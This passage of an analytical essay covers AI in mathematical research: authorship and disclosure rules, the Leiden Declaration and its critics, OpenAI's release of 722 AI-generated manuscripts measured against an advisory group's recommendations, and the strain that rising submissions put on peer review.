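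Other people's unpublished ideas also deserve protection. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) collects accounts from young mathematicians. In one, a visitor heard about a group's open problems at a meeting and later sent its leader an AI-generated proof of one of them. The group was unnerved that the visitor had tried this without telling them, though not surprised that AI could solve the problem. Another respondent loves discussing work in progress but wrote, "I am now afraid to share my ongoing work with people". These individual accounts don't show how common the problem is, but if many mathematicians react this way, the field will lose collaborations as well as goodwill. Asking colleagues before giving their problems to a model takes little effort.

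### Responsibility and authorship

Authors are responsible for the errors in their papers, including those a model made. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 researchers found that they could not trust a tool once and for all and had to keep verifying its output. In a team, each member may assume that someone else has checked the output. The simplest precaution is to assign every AI-produced part to a named person who checks it and can answer questions about it.

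Most publishers refuse to list an AI system as an author. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which requires every author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. A language model can arguably do the first two, but its approval would mean little, and a journal cannot hold it to account. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright agreements.

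These rules can leave the author line inaccurate when a model has had all the important ideas, so the paper should describe the model's part elsewhere. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five results in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. They write that a model essentially generated the proofs, which they checked and edited. They name the mathematicians who proposed four of the problems, warn that no proof assistant has verified the proofs, and have put the original AI outputs online. They also accept responsibility for the mathematics. Readers can therefore tell who had the ideas and whom to contact about a mistake.

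### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians published the fullest statement of these duties so far, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, on 2 June 2026. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists had met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025, and 16 people spent the next eight months on the text. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that they debated every point until all of them agreed.

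The declaration begins with five values and then describes a threat to each:

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true. | AI produces plausible but wrong arguments, and formal statements can be mistranslated. |
| Specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. | Models reuse published work without citing it, and companies train them on work whose authors never agreed to this. |
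| Anyone can in principle verify an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. | Hiring and funding may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of people who lack access to it or object to it. |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before anyone can evaluate them. |
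| Communities of experts build up understanding and choose their own questions. | Questions that suit AI may displace deeper ones, and understanding may be lost. |

The declaration asks individual mathematicians to disclose the automated tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and try to find the sources behind an AI-assisted result. If they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. They should make their work easier to review, with formal proofs where feasible, and credit people, not automated systems. The declaration also asks them to consider whether a tool's developer shares these values, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

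The declaration recommends that organizations and funders develop rules on publishing and reviewing, and hold AI results to standards that suit the risks, such as requiring a human description of the main argument. It also recommends that they support public laboratories independent of industry and provide legal help for mathematicians who work with companies. It opposes training AI on authors' work without their consent. It calls on governments to regulate the AI industry and invest in public computing, and on companies to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of one another.

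The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) notes that *Nature* also endorsed it in an editorial. It reports that some critics thought mathematicians should embrace AI for the opportunities it offers, while others thought the declaration did not go far enough. More than 3,300 people had signed by the end of July. Because people chose whether to sign, this shows strong support but does not measure what most mathematicians think.

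The mathematician Timothy Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign the Leiden Declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he agrees with most of its recommendations but doubts the one that reserves credit and responsibility for humans. He imagines an AI system that finds a problem in the literature, solves it and formalizes the proof, which would leave nothing for a person to take credit or responsibility for. No human has claimed credit for solving the unit-distance problem, and he thinks none should. In such cases, he would give most of the credit to whoever digests the proof and explains it to others. He worries most that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts, so that the literature keeps growing but no community understands it.

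Gowers also questions the demand for consent to training, because nearly all new mathematics appears on arXiv, where anyone can read it, and mathematicians are pleased when a colleague learns from their papers. But a colleague who learns from a paper usually cites it, and the declaration objects that models do not. Gowers would not mind if a flood of AI papers ended the current journal system, which the declaration seeks to preserve.

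Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, replies in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that authorship is a social convention and that communities decide it politically. Physicists have already had to decide who counts as an author on experiments with very large teams. In 1994 one collaboration at Fermilab, a US laboratory, required authors to contribute twelve hours of work a week. Harris thinks only something that intends to be an author can be one. On responsibility, he points out that no one suggested putting the leaking tank on trial after the Bhopal gas disaster. He opposes automation more strongly than the declaration does, and has considered forbidding anyone to formalize his papers. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture and has not signed the declaration either, told him that this would be irresponsible.

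OpenAI cites the declaration but argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent its origin. Credit for an idea is separate from responsibility for a published claim, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A paper can state that a model found the proof, as Acuaviva and Acuaviva do, and still name people who will answer for it. Gowers is right that a formal proof leaves them less to answer for, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and that the result is new.

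### What authors have to disclose

Journals, conferences and public bodies mostly agree about authorship but agree much less about disclosure. The journal *Science*, the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, and the European Commission's guidelines for researchers each set a different threshold for disclosure.

| Rules | Authors should disclose | They may leave out |
|---|---|---|
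| *Science* (2026) | AI that drafts text | Editing for clarity, help with gathering references |
| NeurIPS (2025) | Models that are an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Writing and editing |
| ICLR (2026) | Any use of a language model | Nothing |
| European Commission (2025) | Substantial uses, such as interpreting data or forming hypotheses | Basic help with writing |
| Leiden Declaration (2026) | All automated tools, including proof assistants and other mathematical software | Nothing |

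An author who used a model to correct the English and suggest the hypothesis would have to report both uses to ICLR. Under the European guidelines, the author would report only the hypothesis, and under the NeurIPS rules perhaps neither. Some funders go beyond disclosure. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has not considered applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' own ideas, and it accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher.

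A narrow disclosure rule produces shorter statements that readers are more likely to take seriously, but a broad one is easier to follow because authors don't have to decide what use of AI counts as substantial. Authors who submit to several places can meet either kind of rule by keeping a full record as they work and cutting it down to what each place asks for.

### The penalty for honesty

Few authors disclose AI use. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched about 75,000 papers published since 2023 for statements about AI use and found 76, or 0.1%. When 49 journals from the publisher of *The BMJ* asked authors directly, they disclosed AI use in 5.7% of roughly 25,000 manuscripts submitted in 2024. Many of the other authors may not have used AI. But the American Association for Cancer Research, whose journals require disclosure, compared authors' statements with a detector's results and found that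 fewer than a quarter of those who appeared to have used AI had disclosed it.

Authors have some reason not to disclose that they used AI. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who didn't mention it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing, in which about 27,000 participants rated the same text about 6% lower on average when a label attributed it to AI. Undisclosed use doesn't seem to lower trust, since readers in the LinkedIn study found AI-altered posts as trustworthy as human ones when nobody told them about the AI.

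None of these experiments used scientific papers, so they are weak evidence about how much referees mark down disclosed work. Referees may also have better reasons for marking it down. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that policymakers and patients rely on the assumption that a paper's authors understand it, and a vague statement that AI "assisted with the research" is grounds for doubting that they do. But marking down only the papers that disclose AI use is a poor way to act on that doubt. If 40 of 100 papers used AI and 5 disclosed it, then 35 of the other 95 used it too.

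Suppose an author loses L in credit by disclosing AI use and P if hidden use is discovered, which happens with probability q. An author who cares only about credit will hide AI use whenever qP is less than L. If P is ten times L, that means whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves, but this doesn't deter anyone who expects not to be caught.

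Journals could use detection software to raise q, but it makes mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 100 of every 10,000 papers written without AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by people writing in English as a second language. Newer detectors may be fairer, but a flag is still only a reason to question the author, not proof of dishonesty. Harsher penalties also risk hurting innocent authors unless the evidence is as clear as a fabricated reference.

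Reducing L is more promising. If every paper has to include a section on tools, as the declaration recommends, the section no longer singles anyone out. The form should also require authors who used no AI to write "none", because an omission may be an oversight but a false answer is clearly a lie. Editors could withhold statements about language editing until the referees have submitted their scores, since such editing has little bearing on whether the result is right. They should disclose the rest from the start, because a referee who knows that a model wrote a proof or an analysis can look for the mistakes that models tend to make.

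Authors can also reduce the penalty themselves by being specific. The LinkedIn study's own statement refers readers to the names, versions and prompts of the models it tested, and adds that an AI writing assistant helped to edit the manuscript. It does not name the assistant, which matters little for editing but would matter for an analysis. A useful statement covers what the tool did, who checked it and how, and what nobody has checked. For a paper with an AI-assisted proof and simulation, it might read:

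> *AI use.* Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) proposed the proof of Lemma 3 and wrote the simulation code. We also used it to edit the English. A.B. checked every step of the proof, but we have not formalized it. C.D. independently wrote a second simulation and got the same results. We searched for earlier versions of the lemma until 1 October and found none. We gave the model no personal or confidential data, and our repository contains all prompts and outputs. We are responsible for any errors.

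## Releasing results that nobody yet understands

A result can be correct, honestly obtained and fully disclosed, and still be a burden to the people who have to understand it. Mathematicians seldom worried about this while proofs were hard to find. But on one day in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, and mathematicians then had to work out what was in them.

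### From finding a proof to teaching it

Tao (2026) had analysed the problem seven weeks earlier in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He assumes that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research problems, and asks what mathematicians want from solving problems.

The obvious answer is to solve as many as possible, but that goal rewards wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so somebody has to explain it. Even a clear explanation achieves little if nobody takes it up. Tao ends with five stages:

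1. **Generation.** Somebody finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** A referee or a proof assistant confirms that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Somebody writes it up so that other specialists can follow it.
4. **Digestion.** Referees accept it, and other mathematicians build it into their own work.
5. **Canonicalization.** The field finds the right proof to replace the first one, connects the result to its neighbours and puts it in textbooks.

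AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. It has a mixed record on the third, and Tao expects it to help least with the last. Work piles up wherever one stage is faster than the next. Suppose that models generate 100 proofs a month, of which proof assistants verify 80, people explain 20 clearly and the field digests 5. After a year there are 240 unverified proofs, 720 verified ones that nobody has explained clearly, and 180 explained ones that the field has not digested. Faster generation would only add to the first pile. Tao reports that the Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has vouched for.

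More fluent writing does not solve the problem either. AI editing can remove signs of where the author struggled, such as an apologetic remark, and leave a text that Tao calls "easy to read and hard to learn from".

He explains the wider danger with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Solving open problems used to be a good measure of mathematical progress. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that it was the easiest way to show that one had done something both new and interesting. It also tended to produce new techniques and train students. A model can solve a problem without doing either, and AI companies gain publicity from the number of problems solved. The measure had faults before AI, too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that his most original work was a set of definitions in a preprint he never published.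 His reputation came from a more tedious preprint that used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture.

Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even when a proof assistant has accepted it. The rule would still allow Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which he could explain to experts although no person had worked through all of its calculations by hand.

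### The protest and the advisory group

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Some mathematicians objected that the company had taken up the problem after hearing rumours that two researchers were making progress. The company also faced allegations about attribution and confidentiality. OpenAI has denied that a private conversation about the problem was in the model's training data.

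Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement on the "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of mathematicians. According to Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), the statement grew out of a week of discussion, and the signatories skipped wider consultation because they thought the matter urgent. As summarized in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, the statement argues that solving a problem is a proxy for understanding, so producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster may destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. It adds that hurried announcements leave no time to write papers properly, extract the new methods or cite earlier work, and that students need problems to learn on.

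Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that these objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. No individual can fully absorb the thousands of pages in the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, and a whole community may likewise have to interpret what an AI system produces. This is a fair answer to the demand that one person understand everything, but a weaker answer to the complaint about speed, because mathematicians had decades to work on that classification.

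On 21 September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not release the proofs, so anyone working on a well-known problem had reason to wonder whether OpenAI already had the answer.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With its agreement, they set up an independent group instead and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Gowers, who had not signed the medallists' statement, and Martin Hairer, who had. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), Hairer writes that members are unpaid and may speak freely in public except about confidential matters. By then nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the statement, and he thought it would be hypocritical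 to demand change and then refuse to talk. He admits that companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. One reader commented that OpenAI could have hired academic mathematicians if it had wanted to meet academic standards.

The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September.

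### What OpenAI released

One week later, on 6 October, OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts online in 372 groups, each about one problem. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and to special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement.

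Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. It published complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results, but the prompts for only ten of them.

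The results cover most of mathematics. The model proved that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Another result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model's 199-page proof, which took more than the standard procedure, shows that there are none beyond ⅞ and, by symmetry, none below ⅛. The number of primes up to x therefore differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

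### Corrections and follow-up work

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 papers, bringing the total to 17 of 722, or 2.4%, in four days. The share of papers with errors is at least that high, because few people can have read much by then.

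The withdrawals show how an error spreads through a large release. The model also wrote a 62-page proof about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other papers from the same release, and outsiders had not confirmed them when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right would be 86%.

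The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's shared library, so a specialist can read it quickly. Someone outside OpenAI soon repeated the Lean check, and within days another paper built on the result. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

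Other people made the collection easier to use. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) indexed the results in his field and neighbouring ones and marked which had Lean proofs. On 24 October, four mathematicians invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the manuscripts. According to *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), the manuscripts can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. Volunteers can also offer to review revisions in their own fields.

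AI soon surpassed some of the results that mathematicians might have been explaining. By November they had the computer-verified proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Torres describes, which implies the October result about the strip. The October release also included a cubic lower bound on the size of determinant needed to express a permanent, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November imply that no polynomial size is enough in general. Somebody who spent those weeks explaining the October proofs may still have learned useful methods, but by then stronger theorems were known. It can therefore make sense to wait before studying a result, although nobody learns the methods if everybody waits.

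### How much refereeing it would take

If one specialist spent 40 hours refereeing each of the 722 manuscripts, the work would take 28,880 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work at 1,700 hours a year. A second referee for each would double that. By comparison, three hours for each of the 372 results comes to about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro's time.

The 40 hours are an assumption. First Proof's referees needed about 12 hours for each solution, which would reduce the total to about 8,700 hours, but they were grading proofs of lemmas, and some of OpenAI's manuscripts are far longer. If 42% of the manuscripts have a complete formal proof in Lean, and a referee needs only four hours to check what each one proves, the original estimate falls to about 18,000 hours. That covers only correctness. Somebody still has to look for missing citations and judge whether the ideas are new.

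Only a few people can judge any one manuscript, and they are often the people whose own research it has just overtaken. So in practice the 29,000 hours of work can't be split evenly among the 8,000 people who endorsed the medallists' statement, which would take each of them less than four hours.

### The release against the recommendations

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the document gives further duties to the company releasing it.

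| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published the manuscripts 15 days after announcing more than 100 solutions | Met |
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea | Published manuscripts whose citations can be incomplete, and promised better ones in future | Partly met |
| Write each proof up like a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction | Published manuscripts that can be hard to understand | Partly met |
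| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while looking into alternatives | Not met |
| Record later changes | Kept a public history of withdrawals and repairs | Met |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing effort, but did not name the model | Partly met |
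| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Gave complete Lean proofs for about 42%, and warned that some of the others could have issues | Partly met |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 attempts | Met |
| Fund work on human understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, without saying who would choose them | Partly met |
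| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Said that it was important to continue, and that it was working to release the model | Not met |

The group also asked companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing. Whether OpenAI complied is harder to judge, because it used the announcement to say it was preparing to release the model but also reported the model's failures, which advertisers rarely do.

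OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, which is too short to formalize hundreds of proofs, and the group had also asked for speed. But the company could have released the results in batches, starting with those that had complete Lean proofs, and used the extra time to improve the citations and writing of the others. The group had said that companies should make these improvements themselves because language models make them easy. Volunteers were making them less than three weeks later.

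### Whether an unread proof can do harm

The formula for net effect leaves out how a correct proof that nobody reads affects the people who would otherwise have worked on the problem. Under the formula, such a proof looks harmless. It adds almost no knowledge, but it doesn't mislead anyone or take up a referee's time, and mathematicians already ignore most of what appears each year.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, describes such a problem in *Care for a little more AI?* (Duminil-Copin, 2026). Percolation theory models how water seeps through porous rock, using an endless grid in which each link is open with probability p. Above a critical value of p, an infinite connected network of open links appears. The field's best-known conjecture is that no such network exists exactly at the critical value. Duminil-Copin tried for years to prove it and failed. He met his main co-author in percolation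 because both were working on a simplified version. A related problem led him to revive a technique from the 1980s, which later helped to settle a question about magnetism in four dimensions. He expects AI to prove the conjecture before people do, and doubts that mathematics needs such proofs to spread rapidly, though he welcomes AI for problems with urgent applications.

His experience is good evidence that failed attempts can be valuable, but he is an unusually successful mathematician. Others have spent years on famous problems and produced nothing, and they are less likely to write essays about it.

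András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues the opposite in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He says that new knowledge is a public good and that the public does not pay mathematicians to enjoy looking for it. If cancer researchers refused a quick cure because they valued the slow process of experimenting, people would be appalled. He also expects solved problems to lead to deeper ones, as they always have.

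The analogy with a cure works better for some theorems than others. A drug helps patients even if no doctor understands it, and a faster algorithm can help people who never read the proof. But pure mathematicians mostly benefit from a theorem by learning its ideas. Juhász has in mind a proof that people can read and check, and many of the October manuscripts were not yet easy to read. His argument therefore supports publishing well-explained results more strongly than publishing everything at once. But he does raise a hard question for his opponents, who need to explain why anyone else should pay for the search if it matters more than the answer.

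The two positions can be put into one expression. Let s be the value of knowing the answer, r the value of what readers learn from the proof, B the value of the methods, training and collaborations that human attempts would have produced, and f the share of B that is lost because people stop trying. Then

effect of releasing a correct proof = s + r − fB

For an unread proof, r is zero. If, for illustration, s is 10, B is 40 and f is one half, releasing the proof has an effect of −10, a net loss even though every line is correct. If people study it and learn ideas worth 30, the effect becomes +20. If the answer has a direct medical use and s is 100, the effect is +80 even if nobody reads the proof. Duminil-Copin is thinking of problems where B is large and s is small, while Juhász is thinking of problems where s is large. Nobody has measured these quantities, and f may be low if people take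 their ideas to another problem.

Specialists also can't ignore a proof the way other readers can. Anyone who submits a paper on one of the 372 problems now has to find out what OpenAI's model did, because a referee will ask. A student a few months from a solution has lost the credit for being first, whether or not anyone ever reads the AI proof. If the AI proof turns out to be wrong, people may have dropped their own attempts for nothing. OpenAI limited this last harm by quickly withdrawing the three faulty papers.

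### The case for refusing AI

Max Weinreich thinks that mathematicians should not use AI at all. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), he argues that a paper is valuable mainly because it shows that a mathematician has practised the subject deeply and understood something completely. He thinks people reach that understanding by writing, and that reading a machine's proof can't replace it. He opens with a test from the summer in which an AI system wrote a paper equivalent to one by the mathematician Ronnie Cheng, which was finished but unreleased and which the system could not access.

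Weinreich is sceptical of Tao's hope that people will earn prestige by digesting AI proofs. Checking thousands of machine-written papers sounds boring to him, and he expects companies to automate that too. He cites Tao's own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, which Tao says drew on AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws despite only relaying moves.

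The comparison is a good warning about explanations that nobody has thought through, but it is unfair to explanations like Tao's, because he can answer readers' questions about the counterexample. Weinreich's stronger point is that people may stop learning to do mathematics if they never have to struggle with it. This is consistent with the experiments on students who let a model write their solutions.

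Refusal also has a practical weakness, since OpenAI would not have needed most mathematicians' cooperation to produce its October results. Weinreich replies that mathematicians control hiring, promotion and prizes, so they can decide what earns respect. Departments could reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. Responses to his essay led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September. But another opponent of AI, who writes as tasmin, concedes in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that a future without it is unlikely.

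Weinreich's second proposal, which would be useful even if AI stays, is to let anyone who can show an author's level of understanding of a work claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. Journals would check the claims. This test is close to Tao's rule about talks, but Tao would use it to decide what should be published, while Weinreich would use it to decide who gets credit for an existing result.

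If a company followed Tao's rule literally, it would keep private a verified proof that nobody can explain, and people might spend years on a solved problem. The advisory group avoids this by asking companies to release such results promptly, in a repository and with support for the people who study them. The best compromise is probably to let anyone deposit a clearly labelled proof, but reserve journal publication and career credit for people who can explain it.

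### Credit for explaining

Mathematicians will make AI proofs readable only if doing so helps them get jobs. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how to adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends putting less value on being first, especially where AI can find the argument with little effort. It also recommends treating a readable version of a verified AI proof as an important contribution when the result is significant.

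The participants also want departments to value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI results. This lowers f in the expression above, because a student can finish a human proof and still get credit for it. They suggest that authors who use a theorem cite whichever account will help readers most. Citations that now go to the first proof could then go to a good explanation. Applicants might submit explanatory videos, and departments might accept research statements with no future plans, since AI may make any plan obsolete before the applicant is hired.

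These changes would take some pressure off young mathematicians, who have good reason to worry. According to Weinreich, Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career. But Goodhart's law also applies to explanations. A model can write a clear account of a proof and a script for the video, so a committee will soon learn as little from counting explanations as from counting theorems. Harvard's participants say that authors should be able to summarize their work clearly and answer technical questions about it. A hiring committee can test that by asking the candidate to explain one proof at the blackboard, then changing a hypothesis and asking which step fails.

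## Peer review when submissions multiply

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts all came on one day, but journals and conferences face a steadier surplus of submissions from thousands of authors. A language model can turn results into a manuscript in an afternoon, but a referee still needs hours to read it properly. Referees have also become harder to recruit since the pandemic, the editor Roy Perlis says in Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*

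Editors with too many papers rely on quick signals of quality, and good prose used to be one. Suppose that half of all submissions are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 73% chance of being sound. If AI makes 95% of both kinds read well, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any submission. Judging papers by their prose was unfair to people writing in a second language, so losing this signal has some benefits, but editors have nothing equally quick to replace it.

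Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen while "the underlying argument isn't quite there". The editors of *Organization Science* examined submissions to their journal and found more papers but worse prose, according to The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review*. These editors agree that AI has not improved the papers, but disagree about whether it has improved the writing.

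### How many papers arrive

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv figures up to September 2026, and *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports October's record. The conference figures come from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) for NeurIPS, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) for ICML, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) for ICLR. Such conferences matter as much as journals in machine learning.

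| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, submissions in one month | 20,569 (September 2024) | 42,152 (October 2026) |
| NeurIPS, submissions | 9,122 (2021) | 30,709 (2026) |
| ICML, submissions | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) |
| ICLR, papers with reviews | 4,833 (2023) | 40,458 (2027, by early November 2026) |

Conferences have found more reviewers, largely by requiring authors to review. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, but tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found that reviewed submissions at ICLR grew 12-fold between 2019 and 2026, while reviews grew 16-fold. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell only from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, and most of that drop had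 occurred by 2023.

The number of area chairs, the experienced people who supervise the reviewers, has grown more slowly than the number of submissions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that ICLR had 11.6 submissions per area chair in 2024 and 14.1 in 2025.

Nobody has measured how much of the growth is due to AI. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that the conference counts can't establish a cause, and machine learning would have attracted more researchers anyway. The arXiv figures are more suggestive, because monthly submissions took eight years to double from their 2016 level and then doubled again in two.

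### What a backlog does

Suppose a journal can review 1,000 papers a month and receives 1,100. The backlog grows by 100 a month, so after a year a new paper waits 1.2 months before anyone starts on it. That is tolerable. But arXiv's doubling in two years amounts to growth of about 3% a month. If a journal's submissions start at 1,000 and grow at that rate while its capacity stays the same, the delay becomes much worse in the second year:

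| | Constant 10% excess | 3% growth a month |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog after 12 months | 1,200 papers (1.2 months' work) | 2,600 papers (2.6 months' work) |
| Backlog after 24 months | 2,400 papers (2.4 months' work) | 11,500 papers (11.5 months' work) |

A conference has to announce its decisions on a fixed date, so it can't keep a backlog. If it can't find more reviewers, they must spend less time on each paper. Say that a fifth of papers contain a serious error, and that six hours of refereeing catches half of those errors. If each hour has the same chance of catching an error that the earlier hours missed, shorter reviews have these effects:

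| Papers | Hours per paper | Share of errors caught | Faulty papers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 50% | 100 |
| 1,100 | 5.5 | 47% | 117 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 29% | 283 |

Cutting review time is therefore reasonable only when the excess of submissions is small. If reviews are shortened to handle twice as many submissions, nearly three times as many faulty papers get through.

By 6 November, papers submitted to ICLR 2027 had about 3.1 reviews each, compared with 3.9 the year before, and reviewers rated them on four levels instead of six. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to the public ratings and simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average rating. In the simulation, a paper that many independent reviewers would rank in the top tenth had a 25% risk of rejection in 2027, up from 17% in 2026. Most of the loss of accuracy came from the fewer reviews and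 the coarser scale, not from greater disagreement about the papers. These results are for simulated first-round decisions, and more reviews may have arrived since.

Selection was poor long before this. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and each time the second rejected about half of what the first had accepted. More reviewing of the same kind would help little. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring the 2026 number of reviews would take another 50 working years, on top of 188, and would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

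### Slower, worse and more expensive

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, opened the main debate about these costs with a July 2026 editorial, *AI in scientific publishing*. He reversed the NASA slogan "faster, better, cheaper" to argue that AI makes publishing slower, worse and more expensive. *Science* receives more papers because AI speeds up research and writing, and more of them contain errors that people have to find. Software can flag a false citation or an altered image, but somebody must then interpret the report, write to the authors and decide what to do.

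In a blog post, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp compares AI with technology he bought as a university administrator, such as accounting systems and electronic health records. These systems let him do more, but they were expensive and needed extra staff. He concedes that AI checks make the papers in *Science* better, so his "worse" applies more to the wider literature than to his own journal.

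In a reply that 虎嗅网 republished, Zhao Bin objects that Thorp gives no data on rejections, false alarms or editors' hours. He also points out that *Science* was slow and expensive before AI, and accuses Thorp of treating early faults as permanent. The complaint about data is fair, but Zhao doesn't measure the savings he claims for AI either.

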